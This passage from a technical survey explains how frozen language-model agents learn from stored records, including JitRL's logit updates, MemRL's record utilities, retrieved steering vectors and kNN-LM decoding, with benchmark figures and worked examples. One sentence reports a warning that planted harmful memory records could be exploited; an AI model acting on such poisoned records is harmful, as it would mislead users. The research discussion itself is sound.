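JitRL also needs logits for whole actions, which a model doesn't directly provide. The model first proposes three numbered options. The program then reads the log-probabilities of the numbers or, if the model's provider doesn't reveal those, asks the model how confident it is in each option and converts the answers into logits. It also adds any actions from the neighbours that the model didn't propose, with a starting logit of zero. In the search for customer reviews, the update lowered the logit for "Catalog" from 0.90 to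 0.40 and raised the logit for "Marketing" from 0.70 to 1.40. If those were the only options, the probability of "Marketing" would have risen from 45% to 73%.

### Why the advantage belongs in the logit

Adding the advantage to the logit may look arbitrary, but Li and colleagues prove that it solves a definite problem, which is to gain as much expected advantage as possible while paying a penalty for departing from the original model. If $\pi$ is the model's distribution over actions and $\pi'$ is the new one, the quantity to maximise is

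$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,\hat{A}(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a \pi'(a) \log \frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. A larger $\beta$ makes departures cheaper. At the maximum, a small change in any probability gains nothing, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

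$$\hat{A}(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)} + 1\right) + c = 0$$

where $c$ is the same for every action. Rearranging yields

$$\log \pi'(a) = \log \pi(a) + \beta \hat{A}(a) + \text{constant}$$

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, so this is the update rule. In the worked case without rescaling, leaving the model unchanged scores −0.12 on the objective, because the model gives the worse action a higher probability. Always choosing $a$ scores −0.30, because the penalty is larger than the gain. The rule's mixture of 0.59 and 0.41 scores −0.04, and no other mixture scores higher.

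The proof takes the advantages as given. Li and colleagues also prove that the estimates approach the true values, but only if the number of neighbours grows without limit, each action keeps recurring among them, and errors in the recorded returns average out to zero. The experiments used ten neighbours. An evaluator that consistently overrated some kind of click would violate the last condition, however many records the program collected. The proofs therefore support the form of the update more than the advantages used in it.

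### Results on websites and in games

WebArena is a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, including a shop, its admin pages, a map and a forum. Li and colleagues ran every task five times in a row with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so on the fifth attempt the agent could draw on the four earlier ones. In Jericho, a collection of text adventures, the agent played each of three games 50 times.

They compared JitRL with several other ways of using experience without training. One puts transcripts of past attempts in the prompt. Reflexion has the model write notes on its mistakes for the next attempt, and EvoTest rewrites the prompt and adjusts other settings after each attempt. The table gives success on the fifth attempt for WebArena and the average score over 50 plays for the games.

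| Method | WebArena | Library | Zork 1 | Zork 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 36.3% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Transcripts in the prompt | 43.0% | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| Reflexion | 42.1% | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| EvoTest | 42.5% | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| JitRL | 51.4% | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

One puzzle in Zork 1 shows why recorded results can help so much in these games. The player enters a deafeningly noisy room with a platinum bar in it. The model's first choice was to take the bar, which fails because of the noise. The solution is to type "echo", which quiets the room. Hardly anyone would guess this from the description, but an agent that has found it once by chance can look it up.

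Repeating the tasks makes the main test easier than many real uses. When Li and colleagues allowed JitRL to retrieve records only from other tasks, its success rate on every site was six to nine points lower than on the fifth attempt in the main test. It still beat the agent with no memory on all five sites, by between 1.5 points on GitLab, a site for managing code, and 18.6 points on the forum. Its lead over the best competing method was 5.2 points on the shop, 2.3 on the forum, and a point or less on the other three sites. JitRL's learning does transfer to new tasks, but it often has little advantage there over simpler uses of memory.

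JitRL worked best with few neighbours. On two of the games, it did well with $k$ between 8 and 14. With fewer neighbours the averages were too noisy, and with more they included situations that weren't really alike. Systems that put records into the prompt seem to need even fewer. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent built around a bank of past cases. The agent did best with four cases. Its average score was 59.9 with no cases, 63.6 with one, 64.5 with four and 63.9 with 32, so the first case accounted for most of the gain.

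### The same records as text or as numbers

Li and colleagues also tested whether the retrieved records would help just as much if they were placed in the prompt instead of used to update the logits. They kept the retrieval the same and changed only how the records influenced the model. Averaged over the five attempts, success on the admin site was 52.3% with the logit update and 48.4% with the records in the prompt. On the forum, the rates were 57.6% and 54.6%, respectively.

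Both versions did far better than the agent with no memory, which scored 39.5% and 39.6% on the two sites. Putting the records in the prompt was therefore enough to get about 70% of JitRL's gain on the admin site and 83% on the forum. But the prompt version did no better than Reflexion or a method that stores reusable workflows, so JitRL's lead over them on these sites comes from the logit update. Li and colleagues suggest that models overlook retrieved hints in long prompts or don't follow them strictly. That is plausible, but they compared the two versions on only two sites and with one model.

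### Comparisons with trained models

The JitRL paper's abstract states that the method outperforms WebRL, a system that uses reinforcement learning to update a model's weights. In the main comparison, on 165 held-out WebArena tasks, JitRL succeeded 60.0% of the time and WebRL 46.1%. But JitRL ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and WebRL on Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, so the gap is weak evidence that JitRL is the better method.

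Li and colleagues report fairer comparisons in their appendices, with mixed results. When both systems used Llama 3.1 70B, had the same training tasks and did not learn during the test, WebRL scored 46.1% and JitRL 40.9%. The model alone scored 12.7%, so JitRL achieved most of WebRL's improvement at about a fiftieth of the cost. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and five attempts at each task, during which both systems could learn, JitRL scored 33.0% and WebRL 27.3%. With 165 tasks, chance alone would typically separate two equally good systems by about five points, so neither result is decisive. Both fit the pattern from Atari, where memory did better with little experience and training caught up as experience grew.

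The results on games were similar. Using the same model, Qwen3-32B, JitRL averaged 42.1 on Zork 1, while a standard training method called GRPO averaged 16.2. After the researchers tuned GRPO's settings, it reached 40.7, close to JitRL's score, but it needed 3,200 plays of the game, compared with JitRL's 50. The paper compares the tuned result with a JitRL score of 53.0 and attributes that score to Qwen3-32B, but 53.0 is the figure from the main experiment with Gemini.

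### Scoring the record instead of the action

JitRL's numbers describe actions. MemRL, which Zhang and colleagues built to choose records for a prompt by both similarity and utility, instead scores how useful each record has been as an example. After every task, it updates the utility $Q$ of each record that it placed in the prompt:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

A new record starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If success earns 1 and failure −1, two successes raise the utility to 0.3 and then 0.51, and a failure after that lowers it to 0.06. Recent results count for more than old ones, which helps if conditions change but makes the estimate fluctuate more. Every record in the prompt gets the same reward, even though perhaps only one of them helped. Zhang and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

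Their theory leads to the same formula as JitRL's, with similarity in place of the original model and utility in place of the advantage. If the aim is to choose useful records without straying far from the most similar ones, the best probability of choosing a record $m$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{sim}}(m)\, e^{\beta Q(m)}$, where $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ depends only on similarity and $Q(m)$ is the record's utility.

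As with JitRL, testing on repeated tasks makes MemRL look more effective than it is on new ones. After ten passes through the same tasks on five benchmarks, MemRL's average success rate was 77.2%, compared with 67.9% for retrieval by similarity alone and 63.1% for no memory. On new tasks from four of those benchmarks, the figures were 79.4%, 76.5% and 70.9%. Ranking by utility added about nine points on the repeated tasks and three on the new ones.

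The fifth benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from many subjects. MemRL raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 35.7% to 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to memorising solutions, since the questions have little in common. They then gave the finished memory to another model, Qwen3-235B, whose score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. Qwen3-235B was answering the same questions used to build the memory, so it may have been reading solutions, though Zhang and colleagues interpret its gain as a transfer of general problem-solving patterns.

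Memento trains a small neural network to choose the cases. Given a new task and a stored case, the network predicts the probability that the case will lead to success, and the program puts the highest-ranked cases in the prompt. The network has two layers and learns only from whether the agent succeeded. After five passes through a collection of research questions, accuracy was 85.4% with learned selection, 84.9% with selection by similarity and 84.5% with no cases. The version without cases had risen from 78.7% on the first pass, so most of the improvement can't have come from the stored cases. On three sets of questions that Zhou and colleagues had kept out of the case bank, adding cases from other question sets improved scores more, by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

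Memento and MemRL both keep failures, but neither set of results shows that every failure is worth keeping. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026), a different paper from *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describes a system that filters records by quality before storing them. Removing the filter made the system worse. Removing the raw records of past attempts and keeping only condensed versions reduced success on WebShop by up to 8.2 points. The two findings suggest that a memory should keep only the better records of attempts, but keep them in detail.

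### What still learns when the weights are frozen

An agent with a frozen model can still learn by storing the results of its actions in memory. Wang (2025), in *Memento 2*, describes this as a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure that alternates between evaluating the current behaviour and improving it. Writing a result to memory is the evaluation step, and reading from memory to choose the next action is the improvement step. Wang proves that behaviour approaches the best possible as the memory covers more of the situations that can occur, though in an open-ended task the memory may never come close to covering them all.

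Systems vary widely in how much else changes. In JitRL, only the collection of records grows. MemRL also revises a number attached to each record, and Memento trains its selection network. *Neural Episodic Control* used the rewards to keep training the network that produced its vectors. This probably helped, because the network could learn to place situations with similar values close together, even if they looked different on the screen.

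*Just-in-Time Memory* leaves the acting model unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model, which condenses the retrieved records for each new task. Removing the second model's retrieved records lowered success by up to 14.8 points on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and up to 15.2 on WebShop. Training had evidently taught it, at least in part, to use the records rather than just absorb the solutions.

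Because so much of what these systems learn is stored in memory, a mistake there can spread. If an automatic checker wrongly marks a bad solution as correct, MemRL raises the utility of the records used to produce it and retrieves them more often. Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by planting a harmful record, though an operator who finds one can delete it without retraining. Li and colleagues point out that a memory of real interactions may also contain private information about users.

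JitRL is also limited by the frozen model, because it can only choose among actions that the model proposes now or tried in an earlier attempt. If the model never proposes typing "echo", scoring can't help. The program must also be able to describe a situation in words before it can find similar ones. Li and colleagues expect this to work poorly for chess, where moving one piece can transform the position but barely change its description.

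## Retrieving directions in the model's internal activations

Scoring actions changes the output only at the last step, when the model already has its options, and a record in the prompt helps only if the model follows it. Some researchers intervene earlier, while the model is still processing the context. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes a vector for every token, called an activation, to the next. Adding a steering vector, or direction, to these activations changes what the later layers compute, and so what the model tends to write. For this method, the datastore should hold directions, or the activations from which a program can compute them.

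### Why one vector doesn't suit every input

The usual recipe needs pairs of examples that differ in the wanted trait. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. For each question $i$, they recorded the activation at one layer with the trait's answer in place, $a_i^+$, and with the other answer, $a_i^-$. The steering vector is the average difference over $N$ questions:

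$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

To steer, the program adds $\lambda v$ to the activation at that layer, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so the subtraction removes the question's topic. Averaging over the pairs should remove whatever is specific to a single pair.

Tan and colleagues tried this on 40 sets of questions with two models. For each question, they measured how the gap between the two answers' logits changed as they raised $\lambda$. In several sets, the gap moved in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports the same for 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the format of the prompts used to compute the vector. Irrelevant details of formatting explain part of this. Tan and colleagues found that a vector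 could work better when the wanted answer was labelled "B" than when it was labelled "A", even though they had balanced the labels in the training examples.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering vectors were more reliable when the individual differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$ pointed in similar directions. If the differences point in several directions, their average may suit none of the inputs well. A nearest-neighbour search could help by choosing the steering vector according to where the current activation lies.

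### Using neighbours to decide which way to push

The simplest version keeps a single vector and uses the neighbours to set its sign. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) wanted models to judge whether an argument is logically valid regardless of whether it sounds true. If all students read and some readers are professors, it doesn't follow that some students are professors, but a model may accept the argument because the conclusion is believable. They computed the vector from the difference between activations that led to correct answers and those that led to wrong ones. On Llama 3.2 3B, adding it improved accuracy on invalid arguments and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones, so no fixed strength improved overall accuracy.

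Their method, K-CAST, stores the activation for each training argument with a label $y$, which is 1 if the argument is valid and −1 if it isn't. For a new argument, the program finds the $k$ nearest stored activations and takes the majority label $\hat{y}$. It then changes the activation $a$ to

$$a' = a - \hat{y}\,\alpha v$$

K-CAST raised accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6%. A version that compared the new activation with one summary vector per label, instead of with individual neighbours, reached 81.0%. On Qwen 2.5 3B, K-CAST left accuracy at 85.3% and the summary vectors raised it to 85.9%, though both methods reduced the influence of believability.

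These results are weaker evidence for steering than they appear. The neighbours vote on whether the argument is valid, which is the same question the model has to answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a classifier to predict the answer and then pushing the model to give it.

The lookup can also fail when the stored examples don't resemble the new text. In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Cho and Kweon (2026) built their own version, in which the neighbours determine whether to steer at each token, and used it to identify logical fallacies. The neighbours triggered steering at 98% of tokens, and both models tested got worse. The stored examples were short conclusions, while the test consisted of longer questions, so nearly all the test text was classified as needing steering. When Cho and Kweon drew the stored examples and the test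 from the same set of syllogisms, removing the direction for believability raised one model's accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of one answer on 40 test items.

### Choosing among several directions

Wang and colleagues' method IDEEA, which groups activations into clusters, can change the direction as well as its sign. It works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Because many heads carry no information about a given trait, IDEEA records every head's activation at the end of each labelled example, trains a simple classifier on each head, and steers only the heads whose classifiers do best on held-out examples.

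The program clusters the examples separately for each of these heads, then pairs each negative cluster (examples without the trait) with a positive one. Each pair's direction runs from the centre of the negative cluster to the centre of the positive one. To choose the pairs, the program tries every possible set (720 for six clusters of each kind) and keeps the set whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity to one another.

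A made-up example in two dimensions shows why this might help. Suppose the negative clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the positive ones at (1, 3) and (5, 1). Pairing them in that order gives the directions (1, 3) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.89. Swapping the partners gives (5, 1) and (−3, 3), with a cosine of −0.55, so the program keeps the first pairing. If the clusters are equally large, the single average vector is (1, 2). Adding it would move a point from (4, 0) to (5, 2), past the positive centre at (5, 1), and a point from (0, 0) to (1, 2), short of the positive centre at (1, 3).

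While the model writes, the program compares each head's current activation with all the centres, positive and negative. It finds the nearest one and adds the direction of that centre's pair, scaled by a chosen strength and by how much the head's activations normally vary. For example, an activation at (3.5, 0.2) is nearest to (4, 0), so the program uses the direction (1, 1). A variant called min-perp ignores the centres and picks the direction most aligned with the current activation, to disturb the activation's content as little as possible.

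When Wang and colleagues removed the fixed pairing of negative and positive centres and let each activation use the nearest centre of each kind, scores fell on all six models they tested.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model that refused every question would be truthful but uninformative. The table compares min-perp with two methods that treat every input alike. ITI adds one average-difference vector to each chosen head, and SEA applies the same pair of projections to every activation.

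| Model | No steering | ITI | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

The average gain over the unsteered score was 34.2% for min-perp, 28.5% for the nearest-cluster version, 17.4% for SEA, 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for a single vector at one layer. Much of the lead over SEA comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled the score and SEA slightly lowered it. Over the other five models, the average gain was 19.9% for min-perp and 21.4% for SEA. ITI is the closer comparison because it also steers selected heads with average differences, and min-perp beat it on four of the six models.

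Fixed vectors seem particularly prone to giving uninformative answers. On Llama 2 7B, 37% of answers were uninformative without steering, 45% with ITI and 15% with min-perp. Wang and colleagues suggest that truthful answers come in several kinds, including refusals, and that a single direction pushes the model towards the kind it already produces most readily. That can't be the whole explanation, because outright refusals fell from 37% to 31% under ITI.

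They also tried other traits on Llama 3 8B. The nearest-cluster version raised the share of safe responses to malicious prompts from 74% to 85%, compared with 79% for ITI. A direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations into simpler features, raised it to 92%. Success at turning left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones rose from 12% to 46% with the nearest cluster and to 51% with min-perp, but a single vector at one layer also reached 46%.

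### Building a vector from past successes and failures

IDEEA's labels describe a trait of the text, whereas *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds its vectors from the outcomes of an agent's attempts. The agent tries each training task 16 times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the program pairs a successful attempt with a failed one and stores the activations at the last token of each. It also stores a contrast within failed attempts, between steps that made progress and steps that repeated a command or caused an error message, so the agent can learn something from tasks it has never solved.

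For a new task, the program finds the eight most similar past tasks and pools their stored pairs. If successful attempts at those tasks were unusually long, it uses the pairs that contrast parts of the same attempt, because agents often fail long tasks by getting stuck in loops or making small mistakes. Otherwise, it uses the pairs that contrast whole attempts. It then extracts the first principal component from the chosen pairs, which is the line along which the activations vary most, and adds this vector to the model's activations at several layers for every token the agent writes.

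Pushing too hard produces garbled text, so the program tries a set $\mathcal{A}$ of strengths and takes the largest one that keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original:

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\alpha) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $P$ is the model's own distribution, $P_\alpha$ is the steered one, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the limit $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the model gives two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If a strength of 1 changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If a strength of 2 changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.18, so the program uses 1. JitRL's objective balances the same divergence against an expected gain. This rule doesn't estimate gain, so it uses the largest strength the limit allows even if the vector is a poor one.

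Zhao and colleagues tested the system on household tasks, online shopping, school science experiments and a grid world. The table gives averages across these four benchmarks, but they are only a rough guide because they mix success rates with other rewards. "Workflows" are written procedures placed in the prompt.

| Model | No memory | Fixed vector | Retrieved vectors | Workflows | Vectors and workflows |
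|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 24.7 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 31.9 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 |

Retrieved vectors beat fixed ones with every model. Written workflows did better than retrieved vectors on average, and combining the two did best, so each kind of memory evidently adds something the other lacks. In one household task, an agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. With a written workflow, it kept trying to put away a CD that it had never managed to pick up, whereas with retrieved vectors it made two trips.

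The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the system also differs from the fixed vectors in how it builds the contrasts and extracts a direction. Zhao and colleagues varied how many stored pairs they pooled, but measured the effect on internal features, not on task success. The vectors may also partly encode having succeeded rather than how to succeed, because the context often shows by the last token of an attempt whether the task got done. A classifier could distinguish successful from failed endings 99.55% of the time on the household tasks, which is consistent with either interpretation.

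Using vectors saves space in the prompt but not much time. Retrieving the contexts, building the vector, choosing its strength and reading the prompt took 293 milliseconds in total, compared with 294 for retrieving and reading text. The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

### What a stored direction loses

Retrieved directions may be unusually well suited to steering an agent's habits. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether a direction could also store what a user has said. For example, the program runs a request for new music with and without the statement "I can't stand jazz music" before it, and stores the difference in activations at three late layers. It indexes this difference by a vector for the conversation's subject, and adds it to the activations in a later conversation only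 if the subject is similar enough. Jumle tested 41 statements on two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The lookup worked well. About 98% of replies to unrelated prompts matched those of a model without the memory token for token. But when a reply needed a stored fact, such as the name of the user's dog, at most 15% of replies used it properly, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. Stronger steering produced answers that began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

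Jumle's explanation is that a model with the fact in its context can look it up when the name is needed. A stored direction is a fixed average, so it keeps only the part of a statement's effect that is the same for every later question. Being vegetarian affects most answers about food in much the same way, but a dog's name is needed only at one point in one sentence.

Broad preferences still affected the replies, but weakly. On a scale from −1 (every reply goes against the preference) to 1 (every reply suits it), a moderate push raised the smaller model's score by 0.20 and the larger one's by 0.11. Putting the statement in the prompt raised them by 0.72 and 0.81. When the push was twice as strong, the main judge, a language model, rated 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger one's as incoherent. Jumle had preregistered a test that required a gain at both strengths, and the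 test failed. It would have passed under a majority vote of three other judge models, but one of those had failed a basic check.

For anyone building such a datastore, the most useful finding is that the steering effect depends on what is subtracted. When Jumle subtracted the activations for the opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", replies moved away from jazz. When he subtracted the average for similar dislikes, such as rock, or subtracted nothing, the model recommended jazz, because the stored direction had kept the subject but not the dislike. The same could happen with recorded futures, where a direction built only from chats that ended in a refund may just point towards talk of refunds. Subtracting chats in which a customer asked for a refund and didn't get one should cancel the shared subject and leave more of what made the difference to the outcome.

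### Matching the record to the future

Even among styles, some are much easier to steer than others. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 style preferences on two models. Traits that affect a whole text, such as a formal tone or a step-by-step structure, were among the easiest. Screenplay format and rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, were among the hardest on both models. Many vectors also worked less well on summaries and emails than on the short questions used to make them. Adding several vectors at once weakened each trait or made the text less coherent.

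A direction therefore seems suitable for a future that depends on the same behaviour throughout, such as staying patient with a customer or not repeating a command that has just failed. It is a poor way to get a customer to say "oversized" at the right moment or to carry over an order number, both of which need retrieved text. A plan whose steps call for different behaviour, such as apologising first and bargaining later, probably needs retrieved text too, because the vectors of Zhao and colleagues stay the same for the whole task. A program could retrieve a new vector at each turn, but it would still need a record of which step came next.

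## Does retrieval improve the text that a model writes?

Goals that depend on particular words or facts require retrieved text, but that text is of little use if the model writes badly with it. This concern applies most to methods that search the datastore at every word, such as the kNN-LM and Goodtriever. The kNN-LM is better than the model alone at predicting human-written text. But when the model generates text, each search starts from words it has just produced.

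### Open-ended writing with and without the lookup

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang and colleagues gave models the first 128 tokens of 5,000 passages from WikiText-103 and had them write the next 256. They tested three models: GPT-2 Small, the model that Khandelwal and colleagues had used, and TRIME, a later system that trains the model and the retrieval together. Retrieval had lowered the perplexity of all three by 1.5 to 2.2 points.

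The table gives each score without retrieval and then with it. MAUVE measures how closely a large batch of generated text resembles human text. RankGen is a model that scores how well a continuation suits its opening. Name overlap compares the names in the continuation with those in the real article, as a rough check on invented facts. Higher is better for these three scores, while lower is better for perplexity under GPT-3, a larger model.

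| Model | MAUVE | RankGen | Name overlap | Perplexity under GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 77.7 → 79.2 | 11.7 → 11.7 | 14.2 → 13.1 | 13.1 → 14.8 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues' model | 89.5 → 90.7 | 12.9 → 12.5 | 12.1 → 9.8 | 20.4 → 28.9 |
| TRIME | 90.6 → 87.3 | 13.1 → 12.5 | 11.3 → 9.8 | 22.2 → 23.8 |

Retrieval made the text slightly less repetitive, which may account for some of the rise in perplexity, since repetitive text is easy to predict. But name overlap fell for every model, even though a system that can copy from Wikipedia might be expected to invent fewer names. Retrieval also made little difference with other decoding methods. It raised GPT-2 Small's MAUVE score from 87.1 to 87.5 with sampling from the 40 most likely words, and from 2.3 to 2.4 with greedy decoding. The results were also mixed on PG-19, a collection of older books.

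Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations from GPT-2 Small, one written with retrieval and one without. They preferred the one with retrieval 49% of the time and found 37% of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. A test this small could easily have missed a modest preference either way. Both kinds of continuation contained glaring mistakes. One without retrieval had someone born in 1584 still alive in 1742, and one with retrieval had a northbound road curving both northeast and northwest.

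These results seem to conflict with the NEST paper, in which the kNN-LM made a larger model's text much more like human writing. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' models had already trained on the text in their datastores. Retrieval could help the models reproduce particular passages, but it couldn't introduce a style or subject that was missing from their training data.

### Why lower perplexity may not show in the writing

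Wang and colleagues found that retrieval raised the probability of the correct word only 42% of the time, and the earlier result from He and colleagues was also below half. Perplexity can still fall because mixing limits the losses but not the gains. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, every word keeps at least three quarters of the probability that the model gave it, even if no neighbour used it, while a word to which the model gave almost no probability can become many times more likely.

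Two examples from *Memory Decoder* show how mixing in the neighbours' predictions can raise the probability of one correct word and lower that of another. In one passage, the surname "Jacobi" follows the words "Mark Strong and Derek". The model gave "Jacobi" a probability of 0.12% and the neighbours gave it 9.39%, so mixing the two raises it to 2.4%, about 20 times the model's figure. In the other passage, an actor has a guest-starring role "on" a television series. The model gave "on" 45.5% and the neighbours gave it 8.1%, so its probability falls to 36.1%. Perplexity depends on the product of the probabilities, so the gain on "Jacobi" offsets about 13 losses as large as the one on "on".

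These changes have quite different effects when the model writes. If it samples from the mixed probabilities, it will still choose something other than "Jacobi" more than 97% of the time, so the large improvement in the score rarely affects the text. The smaller change to "on" will affect about one continuation in eleven. That may do no harm if another word fits just as well, but it brings no benefit to offset the many other words that retrieval makes slightly worse.

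Wang and colleagues also found that the best $\lambda$ for perplexity wasn't the best for MAUVE. Some of the disappointing results may therefore come from settings that suited prediction better than writing.

### How one odd word spoils the next search

As another explanation, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's text gradually departs from the human text in the datastore as it gets longer, so the search has less to match. They measured the entropy of the model's and the neighbours' next-word distributions, which is low when a few words have most of the probability and high when it is spread over many. The neighbours' entropy rose faster than the model's as the model wrote more.

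Suppose a shop's kNN-LM is writing a customer's message that begins "I'm returning the shirt because the pattern is". Words such as "faded" would be typical, but sampling happens to pick "loud". This is unusual but perfectly good English, and the model could continue with "for me". The program now searches for contexts like "the pattern is loud". In the shop's records, people mostly use "loud" to complain about fans and washing machines, so the nearest neighbours come from those chats and often continue with "when". If the neighbours give "when" a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it only 0.02, mixing them gives

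$$0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 0.165.$$

About one message in six will now continue "the pattern is loud when". The next search starts from that phrase, which resembles complaints about appliances even more closely, so the neighbours may lead to "it" and then "spins". Without the neighbours, the model might have returned to the shirt. Wang and colleagues suggest that language models can often recover from a bad word like this, but that the neighbours may bring the mistake back.

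The kNN-LM is particularly vulnerable because its formula doesn't account for how closely the neighbours match the context overall. It divides each neighbour's weight by the total, so only the differences between their distances matter. In the earlier example of a new shirt for an interview, adding 10 to all three distances would have left the neighbours' probability for "shirt" at 0.60. The neighbours would still have had a quarter of the weight in the next-word prediction, even though none of them would have resembled the context.

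Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, addressed this by letting $\lambda$ depend on how similar the nearest stored context is. They divided the validation text into 32 groups by this similarity and tuned $\lambda$ for each. On WikiText-103, this lowered perplexity from 16.12 to 15.50. The same rule should limit drift, because neighbours would lose influence as the text moved away from the datastore, but Drozdov and colleagues did not generate text to test this.

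The evidence for drift is also incomplete. Higher entropy means that the neighbours' predictions are less confident, not necessarily worse, and Wang and colleagues present the cause as a hypothesis. Running the same searches on human text of the same length could test it. If the entropy rose just as fast, the cause would be the length of the text rather than the model's writing.

### The part played by repeated phrases

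Some of the kNN-LM's success at prediction comes from finding almost the same passage again. Drozdov and colleagues rebuilt their datastores without any passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the test text, and also removed the surrounding words. The effect depended heavily on the kind of text:

| Test text | No retrieval | Full datastore | Overlapping passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
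| WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| PG-19 | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

About three quarters of the improvement disappeared on Wikipedia, but only 15% did on books. Looser matches can evidently help too. In one book, the correct next word after "thronged from pit to" was "gallery". The closest match described a theatre "crowded from pit to dome", but the sixth-closest had "from stall to gallery".

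For steering, this suggests that the lookup will work best where people keep saying nearly the same things. Customer service may suit it well, since many chats open with the same few requests and staff often follow a script, though an unusual complaint would have only loose matches. Even good matches don't guarantee better writing, and loose ones may not help either. On PG-19, Wang and colleagues found that MAUVE rose only from 8.0 to 9.3, while RankGen and name overlap scores got worse.

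### Common words gain more than rare ones

Nishida and colleagues found that the neighbours predict rare words badly. In their tests, retrieval lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original WikiText-103, but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on a version with more rare words in the test articles.

The model gave "intoxicated", which occurred five times in the datastore, an average probability of 0.52, while the neighbours gave it 0.14. For "song", which occurred about 67,000 times, the neighbours' average was higher than the model's, at 0.53 against 0.42. Rare words were harder to find because their stored vectors were more scattered, had other words as their nearest neighbours, and lost more detail when compressed. Even with 1,024 neighbours, the search usually missed words that occurred fewer than ten times.

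Retrieving more neighbours finds more rare words but also brings in more irrelevant ones. In Liu and Kim's grammar tests, 16 neighbours worked better than one or 1,024 on sentences with rare words, for both models and all three constructions. Sixteen neighbours may therefore be a better starting point for encouraging an unusual word, although Liu and Kim only scored finished sentences.

Wang and colleagues found that retrieval didn't help with 58% of words. Nishida and colleagues believe that most of these are rare words. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because retrieval failed to help with most words in every grammatical category in Wang and colleagues' study, including punctuation and determiners such as "the", which are among the most common tokens in English.

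### Recall without reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added retrieval to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used one datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other kind. The improvement was smaller for the stronger models. On Wikipedia, the general datastore lowered Llama 2's perplexity from 10.63 to 9.74, but Llama 3's only from 9.70 to 9.32.

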